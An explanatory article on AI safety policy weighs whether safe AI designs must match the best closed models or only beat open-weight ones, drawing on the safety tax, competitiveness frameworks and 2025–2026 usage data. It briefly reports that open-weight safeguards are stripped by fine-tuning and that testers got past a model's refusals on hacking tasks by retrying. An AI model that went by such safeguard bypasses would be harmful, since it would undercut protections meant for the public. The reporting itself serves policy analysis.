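# Open-weight models as the baseline for judging whether safe AI designs are competitive

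## What it means for a safe AI design to be competitive

AI safety researchers propose designs for AI systems that would be less likely to cause serious harm than the systems companies would otherwise build. A design may be a way of training a model, a limit on what the model does, or a set of checks around it. Researchers usually judge a design on both its safety and its competitiveness, meaning how well it does against the alternatives people would otherwise build or use. A safe system that works badly or costs far more than the alternatives will find few users, so it will do little to reduce harm.

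How hard it is for a safe design to be competitive depends on which models it competes with. Some AI models are available only through the companies that made them. Anyone can download the others, but these are generally less capable than the best company-run models. A safe design that has to match the best model overall can give up little performance for safety. It can give up more if it only has to beat the best downloadable model, as long as downloadable models stay behind. People who work on AI safety disagree about which comparison matters.

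Competitiveness matters because a design can be safe without reducing the overall risk from AI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) compared his proposals with doing nothing. Doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but it leaves the world where it would have been by default, and Hubinger counted it as no more acceptable than an unsafe proposal. He wanted a safe system to lower the overall risk, and suggested it might do so as a working example of how to build safe advanced AI, as a tool powerful enough to help with later safety research, or by giving its owner a lead large enough to reduce the danger by other means. A research tool has to be good at research, and it hardly matters whether the public would buy it, whereas an example has to be something other developers would want to copy.

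### The safety tax

A safe design's safety tax is what developers give up by choosing it over a less safe one. Many authors call this the alignment tax, where alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Christiano had in mind a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent or intelligent, and the tax is whatever he gives up by insisting on alignment.

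The tax that precautions impose can be a delay in the system's release, extra expense or lower performance, as the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* sets out. According to the essay, one reason developers skip precautions they later wish they had taken is that, before release, they think more about a faster rival getting there first, or the precautions turning out to be unnecessary, than about the harm.

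At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to prefer the unsafe version. At the other, making the system safe makes it useless. Most proposals fall somewhere between, and for those Christiano distinguished two responses, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises. One is to pay the tax, which may mean persuading a single company to accept it, or helping a group of companies or countries to coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce the tax through technical work, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that already perform best. For example, a law that makes every developer run the same month of safety tests is a way of paying the tax, while a researcher who gets the tests down to a week has reduced it.

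Christiano used the term fairly narrowly. The researcher Rohin Shah commented on the slides in Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the diagram applied the tax only to alignment, not to making AI competent or coping with its effects on the world. Shah expected that coping with those effects would take extra work too. "Safety tax" suits the wider sense, which includes the cost of safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, whether they are meant to stop a model misbehaving or a person misusing it.

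A tax matters because people can avoid it by choosing a different model. In a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, quoted in Wiktionary, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that when a training method makes a model worse at its tasks, people have an incentive to use unaligned models that do the tasks better. But a tax does not by itself make a design uncompetitive, because it is the difference between a safe design and a less safe version of the same system, whereas competitiveness depends on what everyone else offers. A developer far ahead of its rivals can accept a substantial tax and still have the best product on the market, while one level with its rivals would fall behind with even a small tax.

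### Kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger found competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into two parts. One part, training competitiveness, concerns the process of making the system. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead, or a group of such teams, could use the training procedure without losing its entire lead. His discussion of AI safety via debate shows how a proposal might fall short. In debate, a model learns by arguing against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Self-play has worked very well for games such as Go and StarCraft, where a computer can score each game, but a person has to decide who won a debate. This reduces the amount of training data a developer can collect, so the model has to learn much more from each example. The developer could train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, though Hubinger warned that this might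 cause its own safety and competitiveness problems.

A safe AI design is performance-competitive if the finished product would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger's clearest example of a design that might not be is STEM AI, a model that learns only from problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Because it never learns to model human beings, it should be much less able to trick them. Whether it is performance-competitive depends on what the buyer wants it for. It might cure major illnesses, and anyone who wants AI mainly for such benefits could find it an adequate substitute for a general system. But it could not help align later AI systems, since that work requires thinking about people.

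Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) instead divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems. It is cost-competitive if it costs less to build or run than they do, and date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner, or at least not much later. All three are matters of degree, so a system almost as good as its best competitor is still somewhat performance-competitive, but less so than one that beats it.

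Kokotajlo illustrated the kinds with scenarios that he did not put forward as the likeliest futures:

- **Date.** Past some level of ability, an AI system improves itself so fast that whoever owns it gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's, at half the price, still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.
- **Cost.** Over several decades, billions of AI agents gradually come to dominate the economy. The designs that spread are those with the best combination of performance and cost, so an expensive design loses ground even if it arrived early.
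- **Performance.** A few powerful factions spend almost a decade manoeuvring against each other, and the most far-sighted of them wins. Having the most capable AI advisers is then far more important than having cheap ones.

The two schemes partly overlap. Hubinger's training competitiveness covers much of what Kokotajlo put under cost and date, because extra expense and delay in training both reduce a developer's lead. The cost of running a trained system fits less easily into Hubinger's pair. For example, having a second model read every answer before the user sees it may add almost nothing to the cost of training but a great deal to the cost of each answer. Kokotajlo's scheme has an obvious place for that expense, so it is more useful for comparing products that people already pay to use.

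Kokotajlo also used the distinctions to examine a general reason for pessimism. If aligned AI systems have to compete with unaligned ones, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that the aligned systems will not. He thought this problem was more serious the more the competition depends on cost and performance. But the gains from cutting corners might be small, and then they would be decisive only if competition were extremely intense. The size of the advantage has to be determined case by case, which requires knowing who the competitors are.

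### Open-weight and closed models

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may not have published the training data or code, so it need not be open source in the full sense. The developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users who run a copy on their own machines can change it without permission.

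A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, or not at all if it hasn't been released. When the developer does sell access, including to the general public, it can monitor how customers use the model, add or remove safeguards, raise the price, and withdraw the model.

At a given date, the closed frontier is the most capable closed model, and the open-weight frontier is the most capable open-weight model. Both move whenever a developer finishes or releases a better model. They also depend on the test, because a model that leads in programming may not lead in science.

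A model labelled open-weight is still closed, in the sense just given, until people can download its weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a new version of its overall ranking on 27 October 2026 and named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model, but noted that its weights were not yet out. The highest-ranked models that a user could run without any company's permission on that date were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

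### Competitive with which rival?

None of the definitions of competitiveness above names a particular rival. Hubinger referred to a team with "a reasonable lead" but didn't say over whom. Kokotajlo compared a system with "the best competing system" but didn't specify which systems were competing. A later paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), keeps Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness". Under its definition, a proposal fails on performance if any AI "that might exist in the world" could easily beat it. Taken literally, that includes systems nobody has built.

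The alternative that a safe design is compared with can change even within a single argument. *Conditioning Predictive Models* first describes competitiveness as not imposing too large an alignment tax, which is a comparison with less safe AI. When it discusses the cost of tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, however, it argues that any other safe approach using language models would need the same tools, so its proposal is no less competitive than other safe approaches. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the proposal can compete with a developer who skips the inspection.

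At least five rivals could fill the gap. The examples in the table come from the October 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis.

| Rival | Who could turn to it | Example, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best released closed model | Anyone its developer accepts as a customer | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Best unreleased closed model | Its developer's staff, and anyone they let in | Unknown to outsiders |
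| Next-best closed rival | Customers thinking of leaving the top developer | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best open-weight model | Anyone who can buy or rent the hardware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 |
| No AI at all | Everyone | People working with ordinary software |

The best released closed model is the obvious baseline for most developers because it is their strongest closed rival. It makes less sense for the company that owns it, which would be comparing its model with itself. If Anthropic had wanted to know in October whether customers would leave over a new safeguard, it would have looked at the next-best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was one point behind Anthropic's Claude on the index.

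An unreleased model does not compete for customers. It can still be the relevant competitor if the concern is what a company does internally, for instance if its researchers must choose between a restricted system and a stronger unrestricted one for their daily work. Outsiders have no good way to compare the two, because they cannot test the unreleased model.

"No AI at all" is usually the easiest of the five to beat, since a design passes if it is at all useful. It is a realistic comparison only where something prevents people from using other models, such as a hospital rule that allows only one approved AI product. It also differs from Hubinger's option of doing nothing, in which one developer holds back while all the others continue.

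The best open-weight model sets a lower bar the further it trails the best closed models. People also use it as a baseline when arguing about marginal risk, the risk that a model or decision adds to what would exist without it.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A company sells an AI programmer with a built-in check, in which a second model reads each action before the system carries it out and stops anything that looks dangerous. The check sometimes stops harmless work too. On a test of 100 programming jobs, the company's model finishes 90 without the check and 80 with it, so the safety tax is 10 jobs. Another company's closed model finishes 88, and the best open-weight model finishes 70. The example assumes that all of these systems cost the same to use and came out in the same month.

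The checked system is competitive when judged against the open-weight model, because it completes 10 more jobs in every hundred. It completes 8 fewer than the other company's closed model, although without the check it would complete 2 more. A customer who can subscribe to either service would therefore get more done by switching to the other company, while a customer in a country where that company does not sell would get less done by switching to the open-weight model.

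## The argument that safe designs need only beat open-weight models

The argument for the open-weight baseline is that laws or agreements could stop customers from buying rival companies' closed models, using controls that no longer work once a model's weights are on the internet. The best alternative to a safe design might then be an open-weight model. If that were true for every customer, a safe design could be the most capable system available even if it were well behind the best closed models.

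The argument has four steps:

1. People adopt a safe design if it serves them at least as well as the best alternative they can get.
2. Governments can license, regulate or withdraw closed rivals, and closed developers can bind themselves by agreement.
3. Nobody can recall released weights, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.
4. So once something binds closed developers to safe designs, the best remaining alternative is the open-weight frontier.

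The conclusion depends on all closed developers being bound. If one of them is free to sell a more capable but less safe model, customers can buy that model instead, and the safe design has to compete with it.

### Where the argument comes from

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Its parts appear in the work of several authors, who mostly used them for other purposes.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supplied the contrast behind the second and third premises in *Import AI 465*, the July 2026 issue of his newsletter. He was discussing a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. Clark wrote that the gap was shrinking between "the controllable frontier" and "the lawless openly diffused frontier". In his view, most thinking about AI policy assumes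 that a small number of companies deploy the powerful models, so someone can intervene in the service as well as in the model itself, for instance by screening requests or checking who the customers are. Releasing a powerful model's weights removes the option of intervening in the service. Clark was making a point about control, and he did not say how capable a safe design needs to be.

The LessWrong essay *We need a hardware moratorium now* comes closer to treating open models as the standard. It argues that even if closed developers had perfect alignment techniques and flawless checks on their customers, their safety work would help only until an open model reached the same capability. This makes the open-weight frontier decisive, but the essay takes that as a reason for pessimism and calls for a hardware moratorium. The four-step argument makes the more modest claim that people would choose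 the safe design over what they could download at a given time, which may be true even if the advantage is temporary.

Other people worry mainly about competitors with closed models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, although no lab can risk doing so alone. By that account, a safe design has to compete with other labs' models, at least until the labs all agree to slow down.

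### A thought experiment

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI fits from a model's results on many benchmarks. Suppose, for illustration, that the best closed model scores 159, the best open-weight model 151, and a safe design 153. Suppose also that all the systems cost the same, that any closed developer could offer the safe design, and that ordinary customers care only about capability.

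Every closed developer now agrees to deploy only safe designs and to withdraw the less safe models it already sells. Without the withdrawal, customers could keep using the model that scores 159.

| Who is choosing | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A company that can buy any service | Best closed model (159) | Safe design (153) |
| A company that must run AI on its own machines | Best open-weight model (151) | Best open-weight model (151) |
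| A fraudster whom closed models refuse to help | Open-weight model without its safeguards (151) | Open-weight model without its safeguards (151) |
| Researchers inside a closed developer | Best closed model (159) | Best closed model (159), if the agreement covers only deployment |

The company in the first row adopts the safe design because the design, though no better than before, has gone from 6 points behind the best alternative to 2 points ahead. A developer that starts from the best closed model could give up as much as 8 points for safety and still match the open-weight model. If the safe design scored only 149, the company would switch to the open-weight model. The agreement might then have made things worse, by moving customers from a closed model with some safeguards to an open one whose safeguards anyone can remove.

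The bar is the higher of two scores. If *O* is the score of the best open-weight model and *U* is the score of the best closed model outside the agreement, then a safe design with score *S* wins these customers when

*S* ≥ max(*O*, *U*).

When every closed developer has joined, there is no *U* and the bar is 151. If one developer stays out and sells a model that scores 157, the bar rises to 157 and the safe design fails. An agreement that covers nearly every company can therefore achieve very little. Each member also has a reason to cheat, since a developer that quietly went back to selling its 159 model would take customers from the members still offering 153. The agreement would need a way to detect and punish this.

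The other rows show whom the agreement leaves out. The company that runs AI on its own machines would have to wait until a developer let it install the safe design there. The fraudster would not want the safe design at any score, because a weaker model that helps with fraud is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Beating open-weight models can therefore win over legitimate users, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei similarly argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

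The researchers in the last row keep their old model because the agreement covers what companies deploy. The essay *America First* points out that companies could slow the release of new capabilities much more than they slow their internal progress. A safe design meant for a developer's own research would still have to compete with the model that scores 159.

The agreement might also slow the rise of the open-weight score. *America First* speculates that if American labs coordinated to slow down, open models from the rest of the world would probably slow down too. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If the strongest model that open developers could query scored 153 instead of 159, they would gain less from training on its outputs. The safe design's 2-point lead might then last longer than past progress in open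 models would suggest.

### What customers want besides capability

Under the first premise, a design must serve people at least as well as the alternative, and a higher ECI score does not guarantee this. Price matters to most customers, and some have other reasons to prefer open weights. UK AISI noted that users can host an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its developer, and can adapt it to particular tasks. They can also rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. A 2-point lead could easily be too small to outweigh these advantages.

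The last of those advantages creates a difficulty for the argument, because the second premise relies on the power to withdraw closed models, and that power makes them less dependable. A hospital that lost its AI service overnight because of a dispute between the developer and the government might well choose a slightly weaker model that nobody could switch off. Governments that used the power often, or without explanation, could push customers towards open weights.

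### Whether anyone can bind closed developers

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, but objected that the government had not explained its concern in detail. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls, and that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials had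 also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

Nobody could have done the same to an open-weight model. Still, the episode only partly supports the second premise. One government switched off two models from one company for less than three weeks. The thought experiment requires every leading closed developer to sell only safe designs for as long as the agreement lasts, and somebody to decide which designs count as safe.

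In the summer of 2026, people inside and outside the labs were still asking for the means to do something like this. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet calling for a slowdown. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws went further and called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

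Both letters were mainly about speed. An agreement on pace could leave companies free to sell any design. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, proposed something closer to a check on the models themselves. As Clark described the plan, an American standards body would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release, with developers taking part voluntarily at first and later under a law. That could keep dangerous models off the market, but a model could pass the tests without being a safe design in the sense the thought experiment requires.

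A developer that keeps its promises can still lose control of its model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from a large group of technology companies, disputes the idea that closed models are inherently safer. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A breach would especially weaken the argument for the open-weight baseline. If thieves published the weights of the model that scores 159, the open-weight score would rise from 151 to 159, and no agreement among developers could lower it again.

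### What cannot be undone after a release

The third premise is well supported for weights that are already public. As UK AISI pointed out, a developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model permanently, because people can copy it, pass it on and run it where nobody can monitor them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls open-weight releases irreversible, and Amodei agreed that developers cannot withdraw weights once they are out.

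Removing safeguards is also common in practice. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. He said that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Users can sometimes get past safeguards without altering the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round the refusals by retrying a few times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no existing method gives reliable assurance for models that people can modify and share without limit.

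Some safeguards are harder to strip out. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. In its advice on managing open-weight models, UK AISI named this one of the two most important techniques, along with audits that give auditors full access to the model. Amodei also saw promise in research on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and AE Studio. If methods like these worked well enough, an open-weight model could itself be a safe design. Falling back on the open-weight frontier would then be less worrying, and there would be less need to beat it.

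Irreversibility also applies only to models that have already been released, so a government may still be able to stop future releases. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argued against treating the choice as simply open or closed, which leaves room for releasing some models in stages or to limited groups. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Suppose such a rule stopped new releases when the best open-weight model scored 151. People could go on using that model indefinitely, but the bar would rise only as far as they improved their copies. A safe design that kept improving would gradually pull ahead.

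Many people would oppose a rule like that. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. If regulators took that advice, open-weight models would normally remain on the market as competitors, even if their developers stopped releasing them.

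### Who can run the largest open models

People who have a model's weights also need the hardware to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model activates only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised parts, at a time. But whoever runs it must keep all of them in fast memory to get answers at a reasonable speed, as the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) explained in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators. 快刀青衣 estimated that the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan, or more than $2 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary household supply can deliver. A smaller installation may be possible, since 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*,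 put the minimum outlay at 2 million yuan. Most individuals and many small businesses could not afford even that.

Most people who use a model of this size therefore use it through a hosting company, which runs the model in a data centre and charges for access. 张 reported that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were ready to offer Kimi K3 the day its weights came out. A hosting company has much the same control over its own copy as a closed developer has over a closed model, so it can filter requests, ban customers or take the model down. A law could require it to do any of these.

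This changes the baseline for customers who depend on hosts. If the law allowed hosts to offer only safe designs, a small firm could not easily use the open-weight model that scores 151. Its best alternative would usually be a weaker model run on its own equipment, so a safe design could give up more than 8 points and still be the firm's best choice.

The rule would be much less effective against large companies, governments and anyone else with a data centre. Other users could rent bare chips and load the weights themselves, and the chips' owner might not know which model was running. Hosts in other countries could refuse to cooperate, and they might not need American hardware, because Huawei announced support for Kimi K3 on its Ascend chips the day the model was released. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent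 wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, but that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out many of the developers that matter. The Chinese company Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July, more than a week before it published the weights on July 27, so K3 was a closed model during that time. If an agreement had bound American developers to safe designs then, it would not have covered K3, and customers who could buy K3 would have compared the safe designs with it.

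A government inside the agreement could block foreign services like this, but only in its own territory. As Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* pointed out, American restrictions on Chinese models might protect American companies at home while giving up users abroad. The bar could then differ between countries. In the thought experiment, suppose a developer outside the agreement sells a closed model that scores 156. The safe design, at 153, would be the best choice only in countries that block that model.

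A wider agreement would close this gap. Amodei thought that safety tests for powerful models would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's participation. He considered limited cooperation possible, at least on preventing biological weapons made with AI, because that is in China's interest too. It may be harder to get countries to give up selling their most capable models, because a country whose companies are behind may see an agreement among those ahead as a chance to win their customers.

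### Building a safe design on open weights

The developer of a safe design can download the best open-weight model and add its own safety measures, so it starts at the open-weight frontier without paying for the original training. This makes the open-weight baseline more realistic for a university or a charity, which could not afford to train a model that rivals the best closed ones.

LawZero, a nonprofit launched by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, planned to use open models in this way. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm, so that dangerous actions could be blocked. It would not carry out tasks itself. According to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’*, LawZero had raised nearly $30 million and intended to validate the approach on open-source models. Such a test can show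 whether the method works before anyone pays to apply it to a frontier system.

A developer that starts from the best open-weight model can still end up behind it. If it takes the model that scores 151 and adds checks that lower the score by 3 points, its safe design scores 148, and customers can download the original instead. The safety tax and the design's competitive shortfall are the same 3 points here, because the strongest rival is the model the design was built from. The developer has to make up the difference with further training, better tools or something else that customers value. To reach the 153 of the thought experiment, it would need to add 5 points of capability.

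This approach lets the developer move to a better base whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out. A separate monitor may need only modest changes to work with the new model, while safety measures that depend on retraining the model must be repeated each time. In either case, the developer would do better to offer the finished system as a service than to publish it for download. Users with their own copy could switch off the monitor or train the safeguards away, leaving them with the original open-weight model.

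## The argument that safe designs must match the best closed models

The argument for the open-weight baseline needs an agreement or law that binds every closed developer to safe designs, and by late 2026 there was none. The case for using the best closed models as the baseline starts from there:

1. Without a binding agreement, developers can go on selling models that are more capable but less safe.
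2. Buyers compare a safe design with the best product on sale.
3. A developer compares it with what its nearest rival will be selling by the time the design is ready.
4. A developer that falls behind loses revenue, and with it staff and influence.
5. So developers will adopt a safe design only if it roughly matches the best closed models.

The third premise sets a higher bar than the second, because a new design takes months to train and test while rivals keep releasing models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model every 51 days on average in the "agentic" era, which began in 2025. Suppose the best closed model scores 159 on the ECI, as in the thought experiment above, and the top score rises by a point a month. A safe design due in four months would then have to score about 163 to match the best closed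 model when it goes on sale.

Most of the evidence for the fourth premise is financial. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated that Google's share of what businesses pay for direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Business spending on AI grew about fivefold in that time, so Google may still have earned more. Investors also seem to expect losses when a developer falls behind. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that shares in Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the top open-weight model, fell by 35% between 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Taboga cautioned that other news was moving markets that week, but shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which build models alongside much larger businesses, hardly moved. A developer with other income can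 probably afford to be behind for longer.

The loss of staff and influence is harder to document. The argument assumes that researchers want to work with the best models and governments pay most attention to the companies that build them. Anthropic has argued that if only careful developers held back, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### What buyers paid for in 2025

The second premise is easier to test, because there are records of what buyers choose. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can use hundreds of open and closed models with one account. The paper combines each model's benchmark scores with its price and daily use from May to September 2025, measuring use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of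 the market, and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models, although the open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. For example, the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at science and programming for about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

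These results show that customers strongly prefer closed models, which is not quite what the second premise says. A customer who stayed with GPT-4.1 was not buying the best product by any published measure. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving such customers to better and cheaper open models would have saved about $25 billion across the whole market in 2025. They extrapolated that figure from a very small sample, but read it as a rough value for whatever buyers wanted besides price and benchmark scores. An established company could probably offer those other things with a safe design that was somewhat weaker than its rivals' models, but a newcomer would find it harder.

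Cheaper models did not get much more use either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. The study compared different models, and cheap models are often weaker, so this doesn't show what would happen if a given model became cheaper.

### Usage and spending in 2026

Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Weekly use of these models nearly tripled over the same six months, but use of open models grew much faster.

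Other companies that route requests between models saw similar shifts. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported that open-weight models' share of business tokens at the software company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, counting only the models Databricks hosts itself. At Vercel, which runs a routing service for software developers, open-weight models had 36% of tokens in July but only 8.6% of spending, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reported that they had 56% of Vercel's tokens and 14% of spending in August, and calculated that tokens from closed models cost about 7.8 times as much. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the open-weight share of tokens above 70%.

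Menlo Ventures found a smaller shift among large American businesses. Its data come mainly from a survey of 400 decision-makers in September 2026, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The average price was about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a strong market for closed models.

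| Source | Whose use | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | Vercel customers | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | Vercel customers | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures | American businesses | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Blake | Databricks customers | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not reported |

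The token shares vary widely because the figures cover different customers. Routing services attract people who like to switch models, and their figures leave out companies that buy directly from a closed developer or run open models on their own hardware. Vercel values all use at list price, so its spending figures don't reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate. Still, closed models accounted for at least 86% of spending in every set of figures that includes it.

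### Which rival the spending points to

Token shares and spending shares can differ so much because one company may buy both open and closed models. If it sends routine email sorting to a cheap open model and difficult programming to Claude, the open model will handle most of its tokens, but most of its spending will go to Claude. A similar split appeared among Vercel's customers in July, when DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens used for programming and Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel concluded that DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing", because buyers first decide what class of model a task requires and then choose on price within that class.

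If that is right, the two baselines apply to different work. A safe design for difficult programming has to compete with the best closed models, because customers already pay a large premium there, while one for sorting email competes with cheap open models. This division was already becoming less clear in July, when customers chose Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for expensive work at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token.

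The spending does not show why buyers pay the premium. Habit is one possible reason, but it cannot be the only one on Vercel's service, where customers can change models with one line of code. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that most of the traffic there ran on models less than two months old. But a customer can adopt new models and still be loyal to one developer, for example by moving from one Claude model to the next without trying anything else.

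Buyers may also be paying for more than the model. Taboga argued that they buy a service that includes the software that runs the model, its connections to other tools, enough computing capacity, and guarantees about security and support. Changing suppliers may mean rebuilding much of this, but companies do it if the savings are large enough. Taboga cited reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

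Another explanation is that the best closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They attributed this to Anthropic's surrounding products, but also thought public benchmarks were a poor guide to real work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* similarly suggests that public benchmarks don't measure many of the most impressive improvements in frontier models.

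These explanations have different consequences for a safe design. A weaker design will lose customers if they are paying for capability, but if they are paying for service and trust, a company could switch its existing customers to a somewhat weaker design and keep most of them. Nagle and Yue's list of possible explanations also includes safety, since closed models might behave more reliably in ways that matter to businesses. The usage data cannot be used to distinguish between these motives.

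### When a weaker model is good enough

The main reply to this argument is that many tasks have a level of performance beyond which improvement matters little. Once several models reach that level, buyers choose on price, privacy or control. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark results, described sometimes choosing a much smaller open model for programming despite having access to Claude Opus 4.6. The commenter chose it because it required close supervision, which helped them keep understanding the code.

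Some large companies reason the same way. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. It moves a job to a cheaper model when that model is not noticeably less accurate. Tinder's technology chief said that frontier models were already capable enough for about 90% of the company's tasks. Better closed models would do little for those tasks, and Tinder will have less reason to pay for them as open models catch up.

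The scores from the thought experiment (closed model 159, safe design 153, open-weight model 151) show what this reply changes.

| Score the job needs | Models that can do it | What the safe design must beat |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | All three | The open-weight model, on price and privacy |
| 152 | Safe design, closed model | The closed model, on price and service |
| 156 | Closed model only | Nothing, because it cannot do the job |

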